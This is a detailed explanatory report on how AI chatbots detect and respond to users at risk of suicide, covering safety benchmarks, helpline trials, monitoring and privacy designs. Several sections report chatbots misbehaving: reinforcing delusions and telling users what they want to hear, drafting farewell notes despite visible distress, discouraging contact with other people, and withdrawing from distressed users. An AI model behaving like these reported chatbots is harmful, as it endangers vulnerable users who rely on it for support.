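In a separate experiment with 1,000 scenarios, Wu and colleagues gave the models only one fact at a time.

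| Fact supplied | Average safety score (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.12 |
| Gender | 3.33 |
| Age | 3.43 |
| Profession | 3.43 |
| Finances | 3.50 |
| Physical health | 3.50 |
| Education | 3.53 |
| Marital status | 3.67 |
| History of self-harm | 3.83 |
| Emotional state | 3.90 |
| Mental health | 3.97 |

The three most useful facts are also among the most sensitive. A company can't get most of the benefit by keeping only harmless details such as a user's age and job. But people often reveal their emotional state in the conversation itself, so a chatbot may not need a stored profile to learn it.

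Later benchmarks have explored both why a model may need a user's background to judge a request and how that background can mislead it. *PSG-Agent* (2025) tests cases in which the same request calls for very different safety judgments depending on the user's profile. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) uses a benchmark called PS-Bench, which gives a chatbot a memory of harmless conversations about a theme in the user's life, followed by a harmful request. The history can make the request look legitimate. This matters in a crisis because someone with a year of ordinary conversations can still be suicidal.

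### What safety summaries add

OpenAI's safety summaries are temporary notes about earlier risk that ChatGPT uses only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. Unlike ChatGPT's ordinary memory, they are not meant to personalise replies. They currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, though OpenAI may explore similar methods for biology and cyber security.

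Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when the model should write a summary, how much earlier conversation might be relevant, and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. The announcement doesn't specify the number of days, or whether users can read and correct summaries about them.

In May 2026, OpenAI reported the new system's results on internal tests the company had designed to be difficult. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

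These are relative gains, and OpenAI didn't publish the rates it started from. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave ChatGPT failing 70% of the tests, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave it failing only 10%.

No model can respond safely more than 100% of the time, so a 50% improvement means that ChatGPT responded safely in at most two-thirds of the long suicide and self-harm tests before the update. For the 39% improvement in tests that spanned several conversations, the limit is about 72%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the limits are lower, at 50% and 61%. These were hard cases, so ChatGPT probably responded safely more often in ordinary use.

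The 50% gain also isn't clear evidence that the summaries help. It was for single conversations, where ChatGPT can already draw on earlier messages, so it probably came mostly from the training that OpenAI updated at the same time. The 39% gain is more relevant, but OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to use earlier context more carefully. Comparing the newly trained model with and without summaries would separate the effects of the training and the summaries.

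OpenAI also ran more than 4,000 evaluations of the summaries, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The model that writes them therefore seems better at choosing relevant information than at reporting it accurately. An average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries contained a trivial error or, if the scale runs from 1 to 5, that five in six were perfect and one in six got the lowest score.

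Suppose a user writes that their brother once attempted suicide, and the summary records the attempt as the user's own. If the user asks about rehoming a dog the following week, ChatGPT may respond as if they were preparing for suicide, and they may never find out why. It could be worse if a summary describes a real suicide plan as a passing remark, because ChatGPT may then take a later warning sign too lightly.

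OpenAI found that the summaries did little harm to everyday chats. In its tests, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. But a test of average quality could easily miss harm to the few people whose summaries are wrong.

### How replies change in longer conversations

Anthropic has published separate results for single messages and longer conversations. They date from December 2025 and cover models the company has since replaced. When a single message showed clear risk, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time. In conversations with several exchanges, it did so in 86% of scenarios. The corresponding rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 98.7% and 78%.

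Opus 4.5 failed ten times as often in the longer test, 14% of the time compared with 1.4%. Length may not be the only reason, because the longer test is also stricter. For example, it checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing. Both tests ran without the app's system prompt, so Claude might do better in the app.

Anthropic's third test has Claude continue a real conversation in which an older model replied to someone in distress, sometimes badly. Claude treats the older model's replies as its own. This technique, called prefilling, makes it harder for Claude to change course, because it tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%. Earlier conversation can therefore make a bad reply more likely, but newer models can be much better at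 avoiding one.

Outside evaluations have found a similar weakness. The company mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and tested six major models on them. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, the models generally handled explicit risk better than subtle signs. Danielle Schlosser, a psychologist and co-founder of mpathic, said that advice also tended to get worse in extended conversations. AI labs pay mpathic to help improve their models, so it has an interest both in finding problems it could help fix and in staying on good terms with its clients.

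Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit, ran a much larger evaluation, simulating more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. To help make the simulated users realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* reports that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions.

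But most models were too willing to help with farewell notes and creative writing about suicide, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. ChatGPT had done this for Sophie Rottenberg. A reply might urge the user to seek support and still supply the requested text. Transluce's finding suggests that earlier signs of distress often don't change how the models handle a later task, which is the problem OpenAI says it has been working on.

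All these tests use conversations that are at least partly artificial. *DistressBench* (2026), a set of simulated crisis conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors, warns that it doesn't measure real-world harm and that a high score doesn't justify deploying a model as a mental health product. It also scores replies as if users needed American crisis services, so a model could pass and still give someone in Manila or Leeds a phone number they can't use.

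### Recognising a crisis and responding badly

More context is supposed to help a chatbot recognise danger, but it makes replies safer only if the chatbot then responds sensibly, which some chatbots fail to do.

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this on companion apps and general chatbots in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. The team, from a Singapore government agency and the research organisation FAR.AI, created six simulated users, including a teenage boy and an elderly widow, and collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each through the products' public interfaces. In some conversations the user was having suicidal thoughts, and in others they were planning an attempt. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each chatbot had recognised the risk, and it flagged any harmful behaviour by the chatbot, such as validating a harmful belief or discouraging contact with other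 people.

| Product | Conversations with the risk fully recognised | Conversations with five or more instances of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 36% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 83% |
| Replika and three Character.AI characters | 44% to 58% | 77% to 93% |

Across the general chatbots, recognising the risk was only weakly associated with safer behaviour. Claude and Grok recognised it about equally often, yet Grok's conversations were eight times as likely to contain repeated harm. The companion apps often responded sympathetically when a user described suicidal thoughts, but were much less likely than the general chatbots to refer the user to crisis services (5.4% against 82.9%).

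The chatbots also responded differently to stronger evidence of danger. When the user was planning a suicide attempt rather than only thinking about suicide, the share of conversations with repeated harm fell from 23% to 10% for GPT-5.5 but rose from 65% to 100% for Grok. Better detection alone would have helped little with Grok, because it had already detected the risk in most of the conversations that went badly.

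The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Six outside experts reviewed the definitions that GPT-5.4 applied, but they didn't check its judgments on the conversations. GPT-5.4 may also have favoured GPT-5.5, since both are OpenAI models. And it may simply have found more to mark when users were explicit. These problems could plausibly change the order of Claude and GPT-5.5, but they are unlikely to explain the large gap between either of them and Grok.

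A chatbot can also respond to accumulating risk by withdrawing. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) asked 43 therapists and trainees to play clients in conversation with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each message added one risk factor, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, until the conversation contained seven. The therapists then marked what each of the model's 829 replies did.

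The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the user to seek help, and it acknowledged the risk more often as the conversation went on. But it invited the user to keep talking in only 14% of replies, and did so less often with each disclosure. For a message about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the start of a conversation to 0.8% by the seventh message.

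A reply that names the danger, expresses sympathy and recommends a professional would pass many safety checks, but it may still feel like a dismissal to someone who has just described the worst year of their life. Judd and colleagues point out that this could discourage people from seeking help, and that talking directly about suicide is generally protective in clinical settings.

The study covers a single model, comparable to GPT-4o mini, and only five of the 5,040 possible orders for the seven risk factors. Each message made the conversation both longer and riskier, so it's impossible to tell which caused the withdrawal. The study doesn't show that today's leading chatbots behave this way, but it does show why a test should check whether the chatbot will still talk to the user.

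### What memory can carry forward

Memory extends a chatbot's context from an afternoon to months. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested how an assistant with memory supports someone after a crisis. Twenty-two people each donated at least six months of conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. From these, the researchers built 1,584 simulated users by varying tone and knowledge of health, and ran 14,256 simulations of 60 sessions each. Some simulations included a crisis halfway through: suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. Only some of those users mentioned the crisis again.

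The assistant rarely gave plainly bad advice, but its advice was often badly timed. In simulations with a crisis, the advice it gave afterward was less suited to what the user was ready for than in simulations without a crisis, mainly because it made recommendations too early. This happened most when recovery had stalled. For example, it would be too early to urge someone to plan a career change while they are struggling to get out of bed. The assistant also often left out things that clinicians expected, such as following up and planning the next steps.

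The assistant gave less premature advice when users raised the crisis again, so what they said that day seems to have helped in a way that having the crisis in memory did not. However, every version of the assistant had memory, so the study can't show whether one without it would have done better or worse. The 14,256 simulations are also based on only 22 people, and the assistant was Gemma 4, an open model, not one of the big commercial products.

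Extra context has other drawbacks. Min and colleagues cite two studies in which it made models significantly more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear. In a third, it led models to interpret users' emotions according to demographic biases. If that is right, a profile that includes someone's age or gender could distort how a chatbot interprets their distress and, based on Wu and colleagues' figures, add relatively little to safety.

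Sycophancy is especially dangerous when a user is losing touch with reality. Futurism describes a Stanford study of 391,562 messages from people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The chatbots appeared to reinforce delusional beliefs over long exchanges, particularly when users had formed close emotional bonds with them. The study can't show how common this is because it included only people who reported harm. People with strong delusions may also talk for longer, which could explain the link with long exchanges.

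Before chatbots had memory, a new chat carried over nothing from earlier ones. A chatbot with memory may store a user's belief that their neighbours are spying on them and treat it as fact the next day. Anthropic's prefilling tests, in which models continued older conversations that might include sycophantic replies, suggest that models often fail to change direction once such a pattern has begun. Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time and Haiku 4.5 37%. But Anthropic hadn't selected conversations that had clearly gone wrong, so many may have needed no correction.

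There is less evidence on dependence. Min and colleagues note that many people begin by asking a chatbot about everyday things and confide in it only after they trust it. A chatbot that remembers a user's divorce is probably a better confidant, and perhaps a more tempting substitute for a friend. None of these studies compares how dependent people become with memory on and off.

### Whether the gains level off

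For short profiles, the gains seem to level off quickly. Wu and colleagues took 50 users from their benchmark and used a search procedure to choose the most helpful facts about each, one at a time. The average safety score rose from 3.33 with no background to 4.10 with one fact, 4.23 with two and 4.30 with three, so the first fact provided almost four-fifths of the improvement.

The study's design somewhat exaggerates this pattern. The procedure looked for the most useful facts first, so later ones were likely to add less, and scores above 4 have little room to rise on a five-point scale. GPT-4o both guided the search and scored the replies. A company that didn't know which fact mattered for a particular user would need more facts to get the same benefit. The model did less well when given the same three facts about everyone (emotional state, mental health and history of self-harm) than when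 given the best three for each person.

A chatbot can also ask the user for the context it needs. Wu and colleagues built a system, RAISE, that postpones its answer until it estimates that it has enough information. It asked 2.7 questions on average and raised the safety score from 2.86 to 3.77. Most of the gain came from letting the model wait and ask, which alone brought the score to 3.56, and choosing better questions added the rest. The test drew the answers from the profiles, whereas a real person in distress might lie or refuse to reply. Still, people who are asked a question know what they are disclosing, and the company doesn't have to keep their answers for later conversations.

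These results cover only a few facts, all correct, rather than months of stored conversation. No public experiment seems to have given the same chatbot a week, a month and a year of someone's history and compared how safely it replies. OpenAI would need a comparison like that to show that it keeps its safety summaries for the right length of time.

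## How detection affects the people flagged

Detecting a crisis is worthwhile only if the person is better off for it. That depends on whether the response helps and whether people confide less once they know software is checking for signs of distress, both of which are disputed.

Most research on chatbots measures what the chatbot writes and not what the user does next, so it can't show how detection affects the people flagged. For example, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but often poor at referring people to help. No published study seems to have followed users after a chatbot showed them a banner, routed their messages to another model or alerted someone they know. The closest evidence comes from a peer support app, a helpline's website, search engines, clinics and schools.

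### Prompts to use a helpline

Koko, which provides the safety plan in Claude's banner, took part in two of the most relevant trials. In 2017 it was a company whose app let people describe their troubles anonymously and receive replies from other users. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested whether a short automated conversation could persuade the app's users to contact a crisis service.

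A classifier scored every post. When it was less than 95% confident, three human moderators decided, taking 77 seconds on average. Of the 29,304 people who posted, this process flagged 1,580 as possibly in crisis. Everyone flagged saw a list of crisis services. About half were then asked how likely they were to use one, and anyone who seemed reluctant could tap a reason for their reluctance and read a brief answer to it. Someone afraid of the police, for instance, would learn that helplines send emergency services in less than 1% of cases.

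Several hours later, 48.9% of this group said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of those who had seen only the list. But only 41% of all the flagged users answered the follow-up. If everyone else is counted as not having used a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%. By that count, the extra conversation led one more person to use a service for every 23 who were offered it.

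This is modest evidence for doing more than displaying a phone number. It comes from what people told the same bot that had encouraged them to seek help, so some may have given the answer they thought was expected. Because both groups saw the list, the trial can't show whether the list itself helped.

*Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) found a larger effect. Social media platforms referred users who might be in crisis to Koko, which randomly gave them either the 988 crisis line number or a more supportive response lasting about a minute. Of those who got the longer response, 78% said they had used the resources it offered, compared with 39% of those who got only the number. Ten minutes later, their hopelessness had also fallen by about a third of a standard deviation more than the other group's (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.67).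 That is a very short follow-up, and the use of resources was again self-reported. Robert Morris, Koko's co-founder, co-wrote both papers.

A Dutch trial tested a similar approach and recorded what people did. The country's suicide prevention helpline, 113, has an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on its website. About 70% of the people who take it score high, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) studied 1,222 high scorers who were reluctant to make contact. They randomly assigned half to get a message tailored to their reason for not wanting to talk, and half to get general advice.

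Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those given the tailored message clicked on a direct link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those given the general advice. This small difference could easily be due to chance. But people who read the tailored message rated themselves as more likely to contact the helpline later, by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale, so measuring only intentions would have made the message look successful.

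The Dutch result is a reason to doubt the self-reported gains at Koko, but it doesn't refute them. Someone who closes a website may still call the next day, and the comparison group had also been asked why they were reluctant. The result is also somewhat encouraging for simple banners. About a third of these reluctant people clicked "helpline" when the test ended with a choice between that and "exit", so a prominent link at the right moment may matter more than persuasive wording. However, the trial didn't compare the two, and its participants had volunteered for a study.

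Search engines offer more evidence about behaviour. In *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019) analysed ten months of searches in the United States, Britain, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Helpline notices made no measurable difference to whether people searched about suicide again. In Hong Kong and Taiwan, Google showed notices and Bing didn't, but their users made further searches at similar rates. The notices didn't appear to do any harm. However, they are meant to get people to call a helpline, and search records don't show whether people did.

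In *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023) counted calls made through an advertisement for the US hotline. It appeared 16,505 times above or among the results of suicide-related searches and led to 101 calls, or one for every 163 appearances. There was no comparison group, so some of the callers might have found the number anyway. If crisis banners did as well, a million of them would produce about 6,000 calls. That would be a good result for so little money, provided the helplines could answer.

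In a second campaign, in Australia, people whose searches openly expressed suicidal thoughts clicked on the advertisement less often (3.5%) than people who searched for things like loneliness or debt (5.1%). A banner may therefore work least well for the people who are easiest for a classifier to detect.

### Digital safety plans

The evidence for safety plans is stronger, but most of it comes from plans that adults made with a clinician. Several randomised trials have found that these plans reduce suicidal behaviour compared with usual treatment. By contrast, people who use the plan in Claude's banner make it alone.

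*Electronic, Self-Guided Safety Plan in Adolescents*, a registered trial, is designed to test something much closer to this. Teenagers complete either a self-guided plan or an educational exercise online. Halfway through the three-month follow-up, they get a reminder of their plan or their list of resources, and at the end researchers ask about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. No results seem to be available yet. If the plan works, the reminder may be part of the reason, but users of Koko's anonymous tool aren't asked for an account through which it could send one.

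*Feasibility trial of a single session of crisis response planning* compared making a plan by chat, in person, or alone with an online guide among 51 teenagers with recent suicidal thoughts. A trial of that size can show whether teenagers are willing to make a plan by chat, but it is far too small to show which method prevents the most suicide attempts.

People seem to accept brief help inside products they already use. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* concluded that very short courses on the social network were acceptable and promising. That supports offering such courses, since they are free and reveal nothing about the user to anyone else, but a user can like a course that does little to help them.

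### A phone number or an introduction to a person

Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found warm hand-offs, or direct introductions to the next helper, were significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. Those patients already had a provider who could make the introduction, so the finding may not apply to anonymous chatbot users.

The reasons Koko's users gave for avoiding crisis services suggest that many would prefer to be introduced to a helper by text. Of the reluctant users, 53% said they just wanted to chat and 14% had no phone. A helper who joined the existing conversation would remove both obstacles. But 20% said they didn't trust professionals, and they might leave as soon as one joined.

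In tests of chatbots for teenagers, two that schools provide, Alongside and Sonar, had a trained person phone the test account's guardian within about 15 minutes, according to Hoodline's *Seattle parents sound alarm as teen therapy bots go off the rails* (2026). Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* warned that no human is there to catch mistakes made by the app most likely to be on a teenager's phone. The tests favour human involvement as a safeguard, but they can't show that students fare better after the call, because no real student was at risk. Schools also have a guardian's number and staff who know the child, while ChatGPT usually has neither.

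A planned trial would compare two ways of helping young people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Some would hear from a professional over social media, while others would receive only a list of resources. Screenwise, a guide for parents, cites the trial's 2026 protocol, by Morgiève and colleagues. The results could be the best available evidence on whether chatbot companies should pay for human helpers.

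### False alarms

Of the 1,580 people Koko flagged, about a third didn't accept that they were in crisis. Of these, 281 said the system was wrong, and 264 said they had been writing about somebody else. Koko had expected only about 10% of its flags to be false, based on how well they matched the labels trained coders gave to posts. The coders judged whether a post contained crisis language, and a post by someone worried about a friend might well contain it.

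Some of the denials were probably untrue. Of the people who called the flag a mistake and later answered the follow-up, 41% said they had used a crisis service. This is a reason to leave help on the screen even after a user says they don't need it. But a company shouldn't disregard denials altogether, because then a person who really is fine would have no way to correct a mistaken flag.

Unneeded offers of help seem to do little harm. About three-quarters of the Koko users who answered the follow-up thought the bot had done a good job, and the search engine study found no ill effects from helpline notices. Neither study tested false alarms that reach a parent or the police, which probably cause most of the harm.

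### Refusals and pauses

Clinicians give several reasons to worry about a chatbot that refuses to continue and displays a phone number. Judd and colleagues explain that acknowledging what a person has disclosed makes them less likely to feel dismissed, and that a specific contact gives them something to do next. A refusal with only a phone number provides the contact but not the acknowledgement. *Suicide-related internet use of mental health patients* cites earlier research which found that suicidal people saw formal online help as too impersonal, and that it sometimes left them feeling hopeless. This finding counts against scripted responses in general, including some banners.

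In April 2026, a California bill, AB 1988, proposed that a companion chatbot should stop replying to a user who, twice within 72 hours, credibly expressed an intent to harm themselves or others. The pause would last until a human moderator had reviewed the messages. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it is meant to interrupt rumination, reduce emotional intensity and encourage the user to turn to people.

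Like Pi's pauses, this could end a harmful exchange or take away a user's only company. The bill's supporters and the clinicians who worry about abandoning users both have plausible accounts of what people need, but no trial seems to have compared a pause with a supportive conversation. Much would depend on how long the user had to wait, and the committee's summary gives no deadline for the review.

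### Police visits and involuntary hospitalisation

The justification for active rescue is that someone who has begun a suicide attempt may die before any other help arrives. 988 Lifeline's *Safety Processes on Social Media* advises people who run online communities to call 911 if they believe a member is at imminent risk, because local emergency services are the fastest way to help.

Helplines can often avoid sending emergency services against a caller's wishes. A 2016 study by Madelyn Gould and colleagues examined 491 calls to the US lifeline from people counsellors considered at imminent risk. The counsellors persuaded about three-quarters of the callers to help keep themselves safe, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter of cases. A company's reviewer who only reads a transcript can't attempt that persuasion, so the study supports connecting users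 with a counsellor before anyone calls the police.

Fear of active rescue is common. Among the reluctant Koko users, 42.5% said they didn't want the police called. This is only the reason they gave, and the trial found no sign that reading about a particular worry made people more likely to use a service. But therapy patients report a similar fear. In a 2020 study, Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber asked 66 people why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. About 70% feared practical consequences outside therapy, chiefly involuntary hospitalisation.

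The best evidence on the effects of involuntary hospitalisation comes from a 2025 study of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, by Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy. They estimated these effects using the fact that some doctors are much more inclined than others to hospitalise people against their will. Among patients whom some doctors would hospitalise and others would not, hospitalisation nearly doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose in the next three months. This is a reason for caution about hospitalising people in borderline cases, but it doesn't show that hospitalisation harms people in obvious danger, whom most doctors would agree to hospitalise.

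A company that sends emergency services based on a few messages would probably do so in many borderline cases. Meta reports how many such referrals it makes from Facebook and Instagram, but the count doesn't show how many people were in danger or what happened to them afterwards. We would learn far more by following up with even a sample of them, with their consent.

### School monitoring software

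American schools have used automated alerts for years. Products such as Gaggle and GoGuardian scan what students write or search for on school accounts and devices, and notify staff about possible self-harm. RAND researchers reviewed the practice in 2023 and found very little evidence about how accurate it was or whether it helped. Some school staff they interviewed believed it had identified at-risk students nobody had known about. Those accounts favour detection, but they are recollections of successes.

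In 2025, the Associated Press reported figures from two school districts. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Some of those students may be alive because of an alert, while others may have spent a frightening night in hospital unnecessarily. The figures don't show how many were in each group.

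Monitoring also seems to make students more guarded. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 58% agreed that they don't share their true thoughts because they know they are monitored online, and 80% said they were more careful about what they searched for. This supports the case for privacy, but the students were describing their own habits, and the questions covered all kinds of thoughts, not just suicidal ones.

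This effect could be weaker with chatbots than with school software, because a chatbot's reviewer is a stranger, while a student knows that an alert may reach a teacher they will see the next morning. It could also be stronger, because students can't easily opt out of a school's software, but a chatbot user who dislikes being monitored can switch within minutes to another product, which may have weaker safeguards.

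### Whether monitoring stops people from confiding

Surveys suggest that distrust alone doesn't stop people from confiding in chatbots. Users in the survey by Tran and colleagues tended to doubt ChatGPT's privacy but often discussed their health with it anyway. NPR reported that Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT what she had told neither her therapist nor her family. Supporters of detection can fairly cite such evidence, but it doesn't show how much more people would have said if they had fully trusted the product.

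In 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues had people answer personal questions from a virtual interviewer, telling some that a computer was running it and others that a person was controlling it. Those who thought they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing things and showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to open up. These findings, which are based partly on observed behaviour, support keeping people out of the conversation. But a person listening throughout is much more intrusive than a small chance that someone will read a flagged message later.

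Confidentiality rules can also affect what people disclose and whether they return. In a 1997 trial, Carol Ford and colleagues played recordings of a doctor's appointment to 562 high school students in California. Some heard the doctor promise complete confidentiality, some heard a promise with exceptions for safety, and some heard no mention of confidentiality. Hearing either promise raised the share of students willing to disclose sensitive information from 39% to 46.5%. The share who said they would go back to that doctor was 72% after the complete promise, 62% after the promise with exceptions and 53% after no promise.

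The safety exceptions had a drawback, but being honest about them still worked better than saying nothing. A chatbot company might get a similar result by explaining in two sentences what its software looks for and who might find out. However, the students were only saying what they would do at an imaginary visit, and none had to decide whether to mention suicide to a real doctor.

Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell by about 20% after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Readers may have feared investigation, which is a different worry from having a parent or friend find out. But the result shows that people can avoid a sensitive subject even when they have done nothing wrong and are very unlikely to face consequences.

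Helplines generally keep conversations confidential unless a responder believes there is an immediate and serious risk, and even then they usually try to work with the caller first, as Anthropic explains to Claude's users. Some helplines go further, such as Trans Lifeline, a peer support line in the United States, which doesn't call emergency services without the caller's consent. Many people use helplines that might send emergency services without consent, so that possibility doesn't deter everyone, but helplines have no record of the people it does deter.

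A caller to a crisis line can ask about its policy before saying anything, withhold their name, or hang up. Chatbot users often have an account with an email address. They may have come for help with a cover letter and mentioned their despair an hour later, so they have had less reason to think about who might read it.

If many users stopped confiding in the chatbot, the company might mistake this for success, because flags would become rarer and the remaining conversations would look safer. The company could check by introducing alerts in a few randomly chosen regions first, telling users there clearly, and seeing whether mentions of suicidal thoughts fell faster than elsewhere. It would still need to ask people directly whether they were feeling better or had stopped mentioning these thoughts to the chatbot.

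## How much detection can be done with less data

People may confide more in a chatbot if they know that nobody else can read what they write. Several designs can detect distress while keeping messages private, or nearly so, but each rules out some of the ways a company can help.

Suppose the user who asked about rehoming a dog is a woman who has named her sister as her trusted contact. She tells the chatbot about her despair late on Tuesday and asks about the dog in a new chat on Wednesday morning. On ChatGPT today, a reviewer might read Tuesday's conversation, and OpenAI might then alert her sister. OpenAI can do this only because it can read the conversation and link it to an account. The table shows what other designs would allow.

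| Design | What the system examines, and who sees it | How long the data lasts | What the design rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping flagged conversations | The conversation; software, then staff | Weeks to years | Nothing |
| Discarding the score | Each message; software only | Seconds for the score, longer for the chat | Human review, and alerts that depend on it |
| Classifier on the phone | Each message; only the user sees the result | Up to the user | Human review, and alerts from the company |
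| Isolated hardware | Each message; only the user sees it | Until the session ends | Human review, alerts from the company, and later investigation |
| Short-lived note | Earlier conversations; the model | A limited time | Any use of the earlier warning after the note expires |
| Checking the replies | What the chatbot wrote; the company sees patterns | As long as monitoring requires | Any response to a particular user's distress |
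| Aggregate counts | Flags from many users; analysts see totals | Indefinitely | Any response to a particular user |

### What companies keep now

Anthropic removes deleted Claude conversations from its storage within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. But if automated systems flag a conversation as a violation of the usage policy, the company can keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. It may therefore keep the scores for five years after the text is gone, when nobody can check them against what the person wrote.

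Tuesday's conversation may not fall under this rule, because telling Claude about suicidal thoughts isn't obviously a violation. Anthropic's retention page doesn't give a separate period for crisis flags.

Claude users can choose whether Anthropic trains its models on their chats. If they allow it, the company may keep de-identified data for up to five years, though it never trains on incognito chats. ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' policies, reads Anthropic's privacy policy as allowing training on conversations flagged for safety even after a user has opted out. If that reading is right, users cannot stop Anthropic from training on some of the conversations they would least like a company to reuse.

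Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, nobody at the company can read a stored conversation by default. A few approved reviewers can open one if, for example, a classifier flags it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic describes these limits only for certain business customers. In June 2026, it began keeping these customers' data for 30 days if they used its most capable models. Anthropic doesn't say in the document whether the same limits apply to people who use Claude at home.

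OpenAI's temporary chats don't appear in a user's history or train its models, but the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety (Axios, *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats*, 2025). In October 2026, OpenAI added a way to lock chats with a PIN. *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (Tronco, 2026) reports that locking hides chats from the user's history and search, but doesn't change how OpenAI stores them or uses them for training. A lock could stop a partner who picks up the woman's phone from reading her chats, but it wouldn't protect them from a court order.

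A court can also temporarily stop a company from deleting chats it promised to delete. In May 2025, a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep temporary and deleted chats as possible evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI later won back users' ability to delete their chats. The order gives companies a reason to prefer designs that don't store chats at all.

Google said in its 2025 privacy notice for Gemini that human reviewers read some chats to help improve its products. It could keep those chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted their history, but it first detached them from the user's account. Detaching them protects users but also leaves a reviewer who reads a suicidal message with no obvious way to find the person who wrote it.

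Meta's staff check a teenager's flagged chat before the company alerts a parent. They can evidently read at least some ordinary Meta AI conversations, though Meta's newer private mode works very differently.

### Discarding the score

The simplest way to collect less data is to delete each score as soon as the system has acted on it. On Tuesday night the woman would still see the same helplines, but no record would describe her as a suicide risk. On Wednesday the chatbot could not connect the dog with her despair unless it had stored the earlier conversation for other reasons.

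The company could still send her sister an automatic message before deleting the score, but no person would have checked whether the classifier was right. Crises are so rare that most such messages would probably make relatives worry about someone who wasn't at risk.

Even showing a banner may create a small amount of data, because something has to record that Claude's banner has appeared in the past two hours. The app could keep that record on the user's device and then delete it.

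Discarding everything also makes a classifier's mistakes hard to find. The Ash audit could find missed cases only because the researchers had stored conversations from consenting users. A reasonable compromise may be for a company to keep volunteers' conversations to test its classifier and discard everyone else's scores.

### Running the classifier on the phone

A phone can run a small crisis classifier itself. In 2024, Meta compressed a version of Llama Guard to about 440 megabytes and ran it on an ordinary Android phone. Apple's Communication Safety feature already uses on-device detection for a different problem. It checks photos on a child's phone for nudity, blurs any it finds and offers help, without Apple learning anything. Apple planned to notify the parents of younger children but dropped this before launch, after critics warned that some children would be in danger if their parents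 found out.

On-device detection adds less privacy than it seems to when the chatbot runs on the company's servers, because the user's messages still have to go there to get a reply. The company wouldn't receive the distress flag, but it would have the text and could run its own classifier on it at any time. A local classifier makes a real difference to privacy mainly when the chatbot also runs on the phone or in hardware that the company can't inspect.

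The phone could also alert the sister without anyone at the company reading the conversation or knowing that a message was sent. Phones already notify emergency contacts when they detect a car crash, and a user could set up something similar for a suicidal crisis. But nobody would catch a false alarm, and a mistaken message about suicide is much harder to explain to a relative than one about a crash.

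### Hardware that the company can't inspect

Meta's Incognito Chat, which launched in May 2026 on WhatsApp and the Meta AI app, runs the chatbot on Meta's servers inside a trusted execution environment, which is isolated hardware that protects data even from the people who operate the server. Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* describes it as the moment when this kind of sealed conversation became a mass-market product. According to The Daily Perspective's *Signal's Privacy Technology Heads to Meta AI, Raising Both Hope and Questions* (2026), Moxie Marlinspike, who built the encryption behind the messaging app Signal, was preparing in March to bring the technology from his own AI service, Confer, to Meta AI.

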